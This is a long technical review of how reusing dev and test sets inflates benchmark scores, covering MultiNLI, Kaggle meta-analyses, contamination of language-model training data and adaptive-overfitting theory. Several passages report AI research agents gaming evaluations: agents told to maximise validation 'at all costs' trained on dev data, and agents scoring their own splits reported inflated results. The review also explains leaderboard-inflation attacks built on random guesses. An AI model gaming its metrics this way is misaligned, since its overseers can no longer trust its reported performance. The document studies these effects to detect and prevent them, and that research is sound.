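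They then divided the sentences at random twenty times and repeated the comparisons. Three of the five improvements were significant in all twenty divisions, and a fourth in nineteen. The fifth, from the LAPOS tagger to the Stanford tagger, was significant in only one. On a cleaner version of the data, relabelled by a single annotator, it was never significant, and the Stanford tagger did worse than LAPOS in fourteen of the twenty divisions. Gorman and Bedrick call the apparent improvement "overfit to the standard split".

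The Stanford tagger's lead on the standard test set was 0.13 points, or about 170 words. A lead that small may come from luck in one test set, even if nobody had adapted to it. Gorman and Bedrick also used a stricter significance threshold for each random division because they were running twenty tests, so even a real lead of that size could fail to reach significance. Their result is strong evidence against trusting narrow leads, but it doesn't show that scores on the standard split are inflated. The taggers scored slightly higher on the random divisions.

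They suspect that the random divisions were easier because sentences from the same article ended up on both sides. In the standard split, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article but only once in the test set. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) reports that random splits consistently overestimate how well systems do on later data, more so than standard splits. It recommends collecting more varied data instead, or dividing the existing data so that the training and test sets differ as much as possible. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) reviews this dispute and attributes it to experiments on too few languages, datasets and splits. Random splits can help show whether one system is reliably better than another, but they are a poor guide to how well either will do on new text.

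### Competitions with a sealed test set

Kaggle, which hosts MultiNLI's permanent test pages, also runs prize competitions that avoid the problem of matching new data to old. As in the 2017 MultiNLI contest, competitors see scores only for a random public part of the test set until the deadline, and scores on the rest, the private part, decide the winner. The two parts normally contain the same kind of examples, so any consistent gap between their scores is evidence of adaptation to the public part.

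Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores were generally close. The largest average gaps came from five competitions, four with very small or effectively small test sets and one whose data was not split randomly. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that 10,000 test examples is a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. Each half of the MultiNLI test set is about that size, while RTE's public dev set is far smaller.

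The results were less clear for the best submissions, where adaptation should be strongest. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and private scores of the top 10 per cent of submissions in the four accuracy competitions with the most entries. The scores matched closely in two competitions and differed by about one point in the other two. The public scores were higher than the private ones in only one of those two, an insurance competition with accuracies of around 55 per cent.

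Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce a gap as large as the one observed. If chance alone caused the gaps, these probabilities would be spread evenly between zero and one, but in most cases too many were close to zero. Such small probabilities were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submissions, which is the pattern that adaptation would produce. However, large test sets make even tiny gaps statistically significant, and many submissions resemble one another, which violates the assumptions of the calculation.

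*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that some competitions showed "evidence of mild overfitting, but always with small effect size". One peer reviewer, on the paper's NeurIPS review page, suggested saying instead that there was strong evidence of overfitting, but only to a mild extent. Another reviewer objected to setting aside competitions whose data was not split randomly. One of these competitions had split its data by person, so that systems were tested on new people, as they would be in practice. The reviewer suspected that adaptive overfitting does more harm in such cases.

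The study is only indirect evidence about language benchmarks. The four largest competitions involve voting records, insurance purchases, spoken commands and product photographs, and Roelofs and colleagues grouped the rest by scoring metric, so they give no separate estimate for written text. Competitions also end after a limited period, whereas researchers have used SQuAD and MultiNLI for years.

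### MultiNLI itself

No published study seems to have collected a fresh MultiNLI test set to measure the effects of reuse. Two other comparisons are possible. One is between a system's scores on the public dev set and the hidden test set. The other uses the English part of *XNLI* (2018), a benchmark for judging sentence pairs in fifteen languages.

XNLI's developers followed MultiNLI's procedure for their English examples. They took 250 premises from each of the ten genres, made sure that none occurred in MultiNLI, and asked the same pool of crowdworkers to write three hypotheses per premise, for a total of 7,500 pairs. The main difference is the fiction, which comes entirely from *Captain Blood*, a 1922 adventure novel, whereas MultiNLI drew on several authors. The developers wanted a benchmark for other languages, not a test for overfitting, but Williams and colleagues describe XNLI on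 the MultiNLI website as additional development and test sets for their corpus.

The English sets have 2,490 dev pairs and 5,010 test pairs (*Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, 2021). XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, scored 88.7 on the English pairs, according to *XTREME-R* (2021). RoBERTa scored 90.2 on the MultiNLI dev set, and *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced XLM-R, reports that RoBERTa beat it by an average of one point on the GLUE dev sets. I therefore estimate that XLM-R would score about 89.2 on the MultiNLI dev set, though the gap there may differ from the average.

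| System | MultiNLI dev score | Score on other data | Change, points | Standard error of the change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.4 (matched) | 84.6 (hidden matched test) | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| BERT-large | 86.6 (matched) | 86.7 (hidden matched test) | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| XLM-R | about 89.2 (estimated) | 88.7 (XNLI English) | about −0.5 | 0.5 |

All three changes are within the range of ordinary sampling error. RoBERTa is missing because its dev and hidden-test scores come from different systems.

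The comparison rules out a large effect but not a small one. Its standard error is half a point, so only an inflation of about one point or more would stand out, and the GLUE experiment suggests a gain of at most about 0.35 points for MultiNLI. Adding more systems to the table wouldn't help much, because they would all be scored on the same two samples. If the hidden test set happened to be 0.3 points easier, every score on it would be higher. A scatter plot of many systems would largely remove this problem, because a difference in difficulty affects the height of the fitted line more than its slope. Researchers could make such a plot by running saved models on XNLI's English pairs.

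Comparing the dev and hidden scores also can't detect adaptation to the hidden test set. If years of leaderboard entries had favoured systems that suit both sets, both scores would be too high and the gap would still be near zero. XNLI avoids this problem for XLM-R because its English examples were new in 2018, after much of the early work on MultiNLI but before RoBERTa. None of the three rows covers systems developed since 2021.

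### Why HANS measures something else

MultiNLI systems score much lower on some test sets. HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, contains pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but may not follow from it. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" doesn't entail "The judge thanked the lawyer". *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) reports that MT-DNN, a model trained on several tasks at once, scored 86.7 per cent on the matched dev set after two passes through the MultiNLI training data, but only 47.4 per cent on the HANS pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis. After a third pass, the dev score was almost the same, at 86.6 per cent, but the score on those HANS pairs fell to 42.5 per cent.

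The 2019 analysis describes this as overfitting to MultiNLI, meaning that the model learned shortcuts from the training data, such as treating shared words as a sign of entailment. A model trained once, without tuning or any use of the dev or test set, could learn the same shortcuts and fail in the same way. These shortcuts fail on few pairs in the matched dev set, so the model's high dev score can still accurately estimate its score on new pairs like those in MultiNLI.

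Other challenge sets also change the kind of example on purpose. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (2020) describes several. One adds the words "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in the MultiNLI dev set, and another adds "and true is true" five times to every premise. MultiNLI Hard keeps only the original examples whose label a model can't guess from the hypothesis alone. Each set in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) isolates a single difficulty, such as antonyms, so that researchers can see what a system gets wrong. Challenge sets are useful because they depart from the original mixture of easy and hard examples, which a fresh test set should reproduce.

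### Language models and leaked test questions

Large language models have changed what a fresh test set measures, because they learn from web text that may include the benchmark's questions and answers. This contamination can raise a score even if nobody used that score to choose a system. It also undermines protocol A, because a test set that played no part in choosing the configuration may still have been in the training data.

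The best-known example is GSM8K, a benchmark with 1,319 grade-school arithmetic test problems. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI commissioned 1,000 similar problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the originals by how often people solved them, how many steps they needed and how large the answers were. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families had consistent gaps across model sizes. The leading models had little or no gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the larger drops were in some versions of Phi and Mistral, two families of mostly small models.

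The GSM1k researchers also measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K questions word for word. Models more likely to do so tended to lose more accuracy on the new problems, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the correlation is moderate and can't show how much of any one model's gap comes from leaked text. The new problems might be harder in some way that the matching missed, or models might be familiar with GSM8K's style without having seen its test questions. The 2026 analysis proposes training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart by their surface features. If it does no better than guessing, the sets are well matched on those features.

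Recent studies have tried to identify leaks without relying on the gap. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests whether a model predicts a benchmark's text better or worse after seeing other examples from the same benchmark. Other examples usually improve predictions of unfamiliar text, so a model that does worse may have memorised the text. In four small open models, 21 to 78 per cent of GSM8K examples showed this sign. None of the examples did in a rewritten version that keeps the wording but redefines the arithmetic operations.

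That study concludes that the original text had partly leaked. The result supports this, but the rewritten version is an imperfect control. Its solutions follow unusual rules that the other examples help to explain, so seeing those examples would probably improve the model's predictions even without a leak. The evidence also concerns the text of the benchmark and doesn't measure how many points of accuracy any leak added.

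Researchers can measure the effect directly by adding test questions to the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small language models on web text mixed with copies of the test set of MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. A single copy of the test set gave better results than any amount of clean training would have, according to the usual formulas for how performance improves with computing power. Training on more clean text afterwards weakened the effect. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect in today's leading models remains uncertain.

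*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) also avoids the matching problem. It leaks 660 of the GSM8K test questions into a model's training data and keeps the other 659 out. Both halves come from the same test set, so a difference between them can't come from different kinds of questions. It also repeats this with reworded questions that keep the same numbers and answers, since a real leak may not be word for word.

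Leading models may have memorised parts of older benchmarks even where their scores on fresh questions hold up. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid part of each test item and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill it in. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. Memorisation is the likely reason, although some older questions may be easier to complete.

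Contamination makes MultiNLI's hidden test labels more useful than they were when researchers worried only about tuning. Anyone can download the labelled dev set and XNLI's labelled English pairs, so a language model may have trained on either. A high score from the GLUE server or the Kaggle pages is therefore less likely to come from memorised answers than the same score on the dev set.

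## Why has reuse done less damage than theory allows, and when does that protection fail?

Researchers have scored systems on SQuAD and CoNLL-2003 for years, yet fresh test sets show little or no inflation, much less than statistical theory allows. The usual formula for selection optimism covers only configurations listed in advance, but teams design each system around earlier scores. Statisticians call choices that depend on earlier results from the same data adaptive.

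### How large the bias can get

According to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), a team that changes its model after seeing its score on held-out data loses the standard guarantee.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out how much difference this makes. If researchers fix k systems in advance and score them all on n examples, the largest error in any score grows roughly like √(ln k/n). If each system can depend on the scores before it, the error can grow like √(k/n). Both expressions leave out constant factors, so they are better at showing how the error grows than at giving its exact size. For a test set of 10,000 examples, about the size of matched MultiNLI, they give:

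| Systems scored (k) | Fixed in advance, √(ln k/n), points | Adaptive worst case, √(k/n), points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 31.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 100.0 |

In the adaptive worst case, the error grows as if the test set were split equally among the systems and each were scored only on its own share. With 1,000 systems and 10,000 test examples, each would get ten.

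A guarantee for adaptive reuse must cover every system that the team could have built, because luck in the test set helps decide which one it builds at each step. A score on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, and the team could react differently to each one, so there are 10,001 possible second systems, 10,001² possible third systems, and so on. The upper limit on selection optimism, σ√(2 ln k), depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, k. That logarithm is 6.9 for 1,000 systems fixed in advance but about 9,200 for 1,000 adaptive steps, which makes the limit too large to be useful.

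### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple way to produce this kind of bias on purpose. Suppose a test consists of yes/no questions and three people answer by tossing a coin. On these five questions, each of them happens to get three right:

| Question | Guesser A | Guesser B | Guesser C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | right |
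| 2 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Score | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The majority vote scores higher than any single guesser, although nobody knew any answers. The guessers' mistakes rarely divide this neatly, but the method works reliably with many guessers.

An attacker submits 1,000 random lists of answers to 10,000 questions and discards those that score below 50 per cent. The 500 or so that remain average only 50.4 per cent. The attacker then answers each question with the majority answer from those lists. By a normal approximation, this final list scores about 57.1 per cent, whereas the best single list scores about 51.6 per cent. With 4,000 random lists, the majority vote would score about 64 per cent, so four times as many submissions roughly double the gain, in line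 with √(k/n). On new questions, every list, including the majority vote, would still average 50 per cent.

Only the last step of this attack is adaptive, because the attacker can write all the random lists before seeing a score. Blum and Hardt tried it on a simulated competition with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public scores. The majority vote had a strongly inflated score on those 4,000 and did no better than chance on the other 8,000. Rounding the published scores helps only if the steps are coarse, about 1.6 points for a test set of 4,000 labels.

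Well-meaning researchers can do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose a team tries twenty modifications to a MultiNLI system and none of them really helps. Each one changes whether the system is right on 100 of the roughly 10,000 dev pairs, and each of those changes is equally likely to help or hurt. By luck, a typical modification gains or loses about ten pairs. If the team reports only the best one, it gains about 19 pairs, or 0.2 points. If it combines all the modifications that raised the score, and they affect different pairs, it gains about 80 pairs, or 0.8 points.

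Dwork and colleagues analysed the same habit in an ordinary statistical model. An analyst checks whether each of d measurements is positive or negative on average across n samples, then adds the measurements up, flipping the sign of the negative ones. If the data are pure noise, the true signal is zero, but the analyst finds a signal of √(2/π) × √(d/n) on average. With 100 measurements and 1,000 samples, that is 0.25.

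Real competitions appear to inflate scores much less than the worst-case theory allows. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest on photo quality in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, scored publicly on 3,600 examples. The worst-case formula allows almost any inflation for those numbers, yet the top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones, by an amount that chance could explain. Roelofs and colleagues later found little overfitting across 120 Kaggle contests, although Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle as clear evidence of it.

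### Systems that make the same mistakes

One explanation for this gap between theory and practice is that researchers build similar systems, so chance affects their scores in much the same way.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. At the classifiers' average accuracy of 75.6 per cent, this agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 between their scores, which cuts selection optimism by a little over a third.

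Mania and colleagues also calculated how many classifiers researchers could score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images while keeping every score within one point of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence. For a list fixed in advance, the standard calculation gives about 257,000. Accounting for the similarity between classifiers makes the number about four times as large. But the bias from a fixed list grows slowly with its length, so for a given number of classifiers the guaranteed error shrinks by only about 5 per cent.

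A stronger assumption, that every classifier gets some easy images right and that the classifiers err independently on the rest, gives a much larger number, about 100 million. Arora and Zhang (2021) object in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that this assumption is hard to verify. Mania and colleagues concede that it isn't exactly true of real classifiers, but they expect the real number to be even larger as a result.

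The main limitation of these numbers is that they apply only to lists of systems fixed in advance. For similarity to limit adaptive bias in the same way, all the systems a team might have built would have to be similar enough, including those it never tried. The bias could then grow like √(√k/n) instead of √(k/n), which for 1,000 systems and 10,000 examples means 5.6 points instead of 31.6. Nobody can measure systems that were never built, but Mania and colleagues did check one adaptive search, in which a program looked for good network designs on CIFAR-10. Its candidates were about 97 per cent accurate and agreed with one another on about 97.5 per cent of images, compared with the 94 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent.

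They studied only image models and left other tasks open. The modest gains that Fregonara and colleagues measured on GLUE tasks fit the explanation, since configurations that start from the same pretrained model probably make many of the same mistakes. The protection would disappear if someone deliberately collected systems that disagree. Blum and Hardt's random lists agree on only half the questions, which is why combining them works so well.

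### The number of possible labels

Scoring random guesses reveals much less about the correct answers when there are many classes, because a random guess is right half the time with two classes but only once in 1,000 tries with 1,000 classes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that, over the most relevant range, the number of test scores an attacker needs to inflate accuracy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. The best practical attack the researchers found needs a number that grows with the square of the number of classes.

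Test sets with more classes are harder to overfit through reuse. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, an attacker needs at least 500 times as many scores as on a two-label task. With MultiNLI's three labels, the attacker needs only 1.5 times as many by the same reasoning, or 2.25 times as many with a practical attack. RTE, MRPC and CoLA have two labels each, so they get no protection from this effect.

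Even on ImageNet, an attacker can get around much of this protection with an ordinary trained model. The model that Feldman and colleagues used was right on 75.1 per cent of the test images, and the correct label was among its top two guesses for 85.3 per cent. They ran 5,200 scored submissions in three ways:

| What the attacker uses from the model | Gain, points |
|---|---|
| Its probabilities for all 1,000 labels | 0.4 |
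| The same, but only on the 10,000 images where it is least confident | 1.4 |
| Only its top two labels, on those same 10,000 images | 3.0 |

The last version turns ImageNet into a yes/no task on a fifth of the images.

Suppose an attacker has a system that can't decide between two labels on 2,000 of the 9,815 matched dev pairs in MultiNLI, and that one of the two is always correct. With the same trick, a majority vote over 1,000 random choices would be right on about 65 per cent of those pairs instead of 50. This would raise accuracy on the whole set by about 3.2 points, even though the system had learned nothing about inference.

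Feldman and colleagues point out that attacks like these take more sophistication, so a well-intentioned researcher is unlikely to mount one by accident. That may explain much of the gap between theory and practice. The worst case assumes that somebody uses every score to extract as much information about the labels as possible, but most researchers only want to know whether their latest idea worked.

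### Recipes short enough to describe

Arora and Zhang bound the error using the length of the published recipe instead of the number of trials. Researchers may have scored thousands of systems on a benchmark, but the one they publish can often be described in a few sentences about its architecture and training. If that description takes b bits, there are only 2^b possible recipes of that length. A guarantee that covers all of them covers the published one, whatever else the researchers tried. The error in its benchmark score is then at most about a small constant times √(b/n), where n is the number of test examples.

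Counting a network's parameters would make b enormous, so Arora and Zhang count only what another expert would need to train an equally good network from a new random start. The expert must not know anything that researchers learned from the test set. Arora and Zhang therefore imagine a referee who knew everything about the field when the test set was made and has been asleep ever since, like Rip van Winkle. This referee would understand "Train with momentum 0.9", because momentum (a way of smoothing the adjustments during training) was already well known. Batch normalisation came later and may have become popular because it raised scores on that test set, so a recipe that uses it must include a full explanation.

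They wrote such descriptions for two ImageNet models, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264. The descriptions took between 362 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English text and whether the referee already knew AlexNet, an earlier model. ResNet-152 had an error rate of 4.49 per cent on the 50,000 images, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. With 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on its true error rate is 7.39 to 9.49 per cent. For DenseNet-264, the measured error was 5.29 per cent and the limit is 8.08 to 10.35 per cent.

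These limits are 2.8 to 5.1 points above the measured errors. They are useful because they hold however many systems researchers tried, while the adaptive worst case gives no usable limit for thousands of trials. But they don't estimate the actual inflation.

The guarantee is weak for the smaller benchmarks in NLP. If a recipe that takes 400 bits to describe had an error rate of 10 per cent on the matched MultiNLI dev set, the same formula would allow a true error rate of up to 19.6 per cent. On RTE's 277 dev examples, the formula would not rule out a system that guesses at random. Short descriptions can help explain why MultiNLI scores have held up, but they can't guarantee differences of a point or less.

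Bit counts also depend on judgement. Arora and Zhang counted 426 bits for ResNet-152 under one rule for encoding English text and 556 under another. A human referee has to imagine having forgotten years of research.

### Testing the explanation on research agents

Unlike a person, a language model can start afresh, because a new copy has no information about an earlier copy's work except what its prompt contains. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this to test whether successful recipes are short. Their research agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus that wrote and ran their own training code.

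In the experiment, an agent called the explorer trained models on a task for up to several hundred rounds and received a dev set score after each one. Its neutral instructions were to try a range of approaches and let the metric decide. Whenever it reached a new best score, another agent read its logs and code and compressed the recipe into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, the reproducer, then trained a model using only that prompt and the training data. It never saw the dev set or the explorer's code, so information about the dev set could reach it only through the prompt.

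Three of the eight tasks were language tasks, which involved judging film reviews in SST-2 (one of the GLUE tasks), predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and modelling Wikipedia text. The other five were predicting income from census records, classifying artificial gene data, classifying images in CIFAR-10 and in ImageNet, and generating images. The dev sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples each.

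The explorers' dev scores stayed close to their scores on separate holdout data on all eight tasks. The explorers reached 41 new best scores, and the reproducers matched 38 of them with 32-token prompts and 38 with 64-token prompts. The three failures were two ImageNet models and one CIFAR-10 model. For Wikipedia text, the recipe still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at 8, when the prompt no longer had room for the batch size and two details of the network.

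One of the SST-2 prompts specifies DistilBERT, an optimiser, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other standard settings, which is about as much detail as most NLP papers give about fine-tuning.

However, a reproducer counted as matching the explorer if its score was at most 5 per cent worse in relative terms, which is a loose standard on easy tasks. The best SST-2 models were about 94 per cent accurate, so a reproducer could pass with 90. Reproducers given no recipe averaged 91.1 per cent, which would also have passed. The SST-2 result therefore shows little about compression. The results are more informative for tasks where the later recipes were much better than the explorer's first attempt.

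Unlike the sleeping referee, these agents start with information about which methods do well on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SST-2, because Claude was trained on much of the published research on those benchmarks. Researchers found some of those methods by repeatedly scoring systems on the same benchmarks, and a short prompt may work partly because it can name those methods. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have memorised parts of the dev data in training, and suggest repeating the experiment on datasets collected after the model's training ended.

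### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues also tried telling the explorer only whether each new model had beaten the previous best, a stricter version of a leaderboard rule that Blum and Hardt had proposed. On all eight tasks, explorers with this feedback did as well on holdout data as those that saw full scores, or slightly better.

One-bit feedback allows a far better guarantee than exact scores because the explorer can react to fewer possible outcomes. The explorer could run at most 50 trials and had to stop after seven improvements. The first trial always counts as an improvement, so at most 14 million feedback sequences can lead to the seventh, depending on which six of the other 49 trials were improvements. With 5,000 dev examples, this limits the error in the final score to 4.7 points with 95 per cent confidence. With exact scores from all 50 trials, the same counting method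 would give a limit of about 21 points.

Refining the formula for accuracy scores lowered the limits to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, and the actual gaps between dev and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points. On SST-2, the final accuracy was 94.3 per cent, with a margin of about one point.

This supports an explanation that Blum and Hardt suggested for ordinary research. If researchers use the test set only to check whether a new system is clearly better than the last one, they learn very little about individual examples. They can still make progress, because good ideas often improve the score by more than the noise.

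### When agents can see the dev examples

To find out when the protection breaks down, Bertran and colleagues gave the explorers full access to the dev examples and labels. They told the explorers to maximise the validation score "at all costs" and said that earlier agents had achieved very strong results. For some tasks they also used much smaller dev sets, with 200 examples for CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet, or added wrong labels to the data.

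Of 102 new best scores, 38 were more than 10 per cent better, in relative terms, than the same model's score on holdout data. On every task the agents found that training on the dev data worked best. Some fine-tuned their models on dev examples, some added dev examples to the training set, and on two tasks the agents switched to training on dev data alone. Reproducers who worked from 128-token prompts without access to the dev set matched none of those 38 scores. They also failed to match 6 of the other 64, so a failed reproduction is good but imperfect evidence of this kind of inflation.

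The instructions and the access changed together in every case, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The agents couldn't train on examples they couldn't see, though, so access was necessary. NLP researchers usually have that access, because the GLUE dev sets are public.

The reproduction check would miss most of the inflation that comes from choosing configurations. Its thresholds are 10 per cent for the gap between dev and holdout scores and 5 per cent for a failed reproduction. Fregonara and colleagues measured test-tuning gains of at most 2.8 points on GLUE tasks. On a score of 70, that is 4 per cent, which is below both thresholds.

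### Many automated trials

Agents can run far more experiments than people can, and the evidence on how much this inflates scores is mixed. Much of that evidence comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents enter past Kaggle competitions and earn medals based on where they would have placed. Toledo and colleagues (2025) compared choosing an agent's final entry by its validation score with choosing it by its test score. According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), choosing by test score raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

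This is the gain from tuning on the test set, measured in medals. Part of it comes from better entries that the validation score failed to pick, and part from entries that were only lucky on the test set. Medals depend on a cut-off, so a small change in score can turn a near miss into a medal.

Agents in those earlier systems often did worse on the test data the longer they searched. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced this with agents that chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. They then fixed the splits in advance, hid the labels, and had a separate program do the scoring. They used 10 per cent of the labelled data to guide the search and kept another 10 per cent for choosing the final entry. The measure below is percentile rank, roughly the percentage of entries on the competition's leaderboard that the agent would have beaten.

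| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents split the data and report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden splits and separate scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With fixed splits, it made little difference whether they chose the final entry on the data that had guided the search or on untouched data. They conclude that the earlier decline came from noise in the evaluation, not from the agents memorising the validation data.

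Much of that noise would still count as selection optimism. If every candidate has its own validation split, some get easy splits and look better than they are. A fixed split removes this advantage because all candidates are scored on the same examples. The new procedure also prevented other errors, such as a bug in an agent's scoring code that produced a perfect score, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. Choosing by test score would still have gained about 4 percentile points after 24 hours, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that agents with more computing power may yet overfit.

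Trying many configurations inflates the best score much more on a small dev set than on a large one. If an automated search tried 10,000 equally good configurations whose scores had a correlation of 0.8, the best score would be about 0.6 points too high on the matched MultiNLI dev set, but 4.5 points too high on RTE's 277 dev examples. Those figures assume a list of configurations fixed in advance. An adaptive search can inflate the score more, and an attack much more. On 277 yes/no questions, a majority vote built from 1,000 random answer lists would score about 86 per cent.

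Submission limits protect hidden test sets against this, but a public dev set has none.

### Publishing only the best variant

Protocol C, publishing the best of several test scores, also inflates scores on hidden test sets. Arora and Zhang describe it as normal practice for teams to try huge numbers of models through automated search and publish only the best.

If a team submits ten equally good variants to a hidden test set the size of matched MultiNLI's, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the best score will be about 0.25 points too high on average. That is a small error in measuring the system's accuracy, but it is larger than RoBERTa's winning margin on GLUE.

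None of the three explanations prevents this. Similar mistakes reduce the inflation, but the calculation already allows for that. The number of classes matters little because the team is only choosing the highest score, not trying to work out the labels. A short recipe limits how wrong a score can be, but on a test set of this size that limit is several points, far larger than the gap between neighbouring leaderboard entries.

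## How can authors avoid the inflation, and how can readers allow for it?

Authors avoid selection optimism if they choose the configuration on one set of examples and report the score on another. When the test labels are hidden, the dev set is the only labelled data outside the training set, so authors can hold out some training examples to serve as one of the two sets. MultiNLI's training set is large enough for this.

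Wang, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Thought for Sentence Encoder Pre-training*, held out 5 per cent of the training data for choosing configurations and used the official dev sets as test sets. On MultiNLI this gave them about 19,600 pairs for choosing and left 373,000 for training. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, also chose configurations on held-out training data, using as many pairs as the matched dev set contains. For the mismatched genres, which don't occur in the training data, they chose on one half of the official dev set and tested on the other. Testing on half the set raises the standard error of the mismatched score from about 0.36 to 0.51 points.

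A team working on MultiNLI could proceed in this order:

1. Set aside 5 per cent of the training pairs as a selection set. Keep pairs with the same premise together, since each premise comes with several hypotheses.
2. Fix the search ranges and the number of configurations, and give the baselines the same number.
3. Use only the selection set to stop training and compare configurations. Save every configuration's predictions.
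4. Score the chosen system once on the official dev set, or submit it once to the GLUE server.
5. Name the split in every table, including the ablations, and state how many configurations the team tried, including abandoned ones.

If the score in step 4 is disappointing and the team goes back to step 2, the procedure becomes protocol C with two candidates. The paper should then report both scores.

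This has few drawbacks on MultiNLI. The selection set is twice the size of the matched dev set, so scores on it have a standard error of only about 0.25 points, and the team can add its pairs back to the training data for the final run. Its labels are a little less reliable, because only the dev and test pairs got labels from four extra workers, but that affects all configurations in much the same way.

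On RTE, 5 per cent of the 2,490 training examples is only about 125, which would give a standard error of 3.9 points, too large to distinguish between most configurations. Tasks with so little data need a method that reuses it more carefully.

### A separate split for checkpoints

Van der Goot tested the proposed fourth split, the tune split, with two parsers on nine languages, dividing the last 3,000 sentences of each dataset equally into tune, dev and test sets. One procedure used the dev set to choose both checkpoints and hyperparameters, and added the tune sentences to the training data. The other chose checkpoints on the tune set and hyperparameters on the dev set, then added the tune sentences to the training data for the final run.

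The two procedures chose different hyperparameters in 15 of the 18 comparisons, but their test scores never differed by more than 0.8 points, and none of the differences was significant. The paper nevertheless concludes that the tune split clearly improved one parser, which the results don't support.

Van der Goot then repeated the experiment with at most 2,000 training sentences per language and again reported no significant difference. But with the tune split, one parser scored 82.5 instead of 73.2 on Chinese and 88.3 instead of 83.6 on Russian. Gaps that size would normally be significant, so a run may have failed or the table may contain a mistake. Van der Goot chose not to keep trying datasets until one gave a significant result.

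The experiments therefore give no good reason to expect a tune split to produce a better system. Its advantage is that the dev set plays no part in training, so researchers can use it instead of the test set for ablations and error analysis.

### Reporting the number of trials

Readers can judge a best score better if they know how many trials produced it. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting expected validation performance, the best dev score a team should expect after n random trials. This requires no extra training, because it uses the scores from the search the team has already run.

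Sort the B scores from lowest to highest. If a team drew n scores at random from this list, with repeats allowed, the chance that the i-th score would be the best of them is:

(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n

Multiplying each score by its chance and adding the results gives the expected best score.

Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a small neural network on a task with five grades of sentiment. Five of their dev scores were 31.1, 32.0, 38.8, 39.5 and 39.8 for logistic regression, and 26.1, 26.4, 36.1, 38.9 and 40.5 for the network. With two trials, the weights on these scores, from lowest to highest, are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the expected best score is 38.2 for logistic regression and 36.9 for the network.

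| Trials | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.2 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 38.2 | 36.9 |
| 3 | 39.1 | 38.5 |
| 4 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| 5 | 39.6 | 39.7 |

Reporting only the best scores would put the network 0.7 points ahead, but a team that could run at most four trials should still expect a higher score from logistic regression. Using all 50 of their trials for each model, Dodge and colleagues found that the network overtook logistic regression at about ten trials.

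The formula tends to underestimate, giving 39.7 for the network's best of five when the actual value is 40.5. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared it with an unbiased alternative. The alternative varied more from one search to the next, and with 15 to 30 trials per model it more often favoured the worse of two models, so they recommend the original formula.

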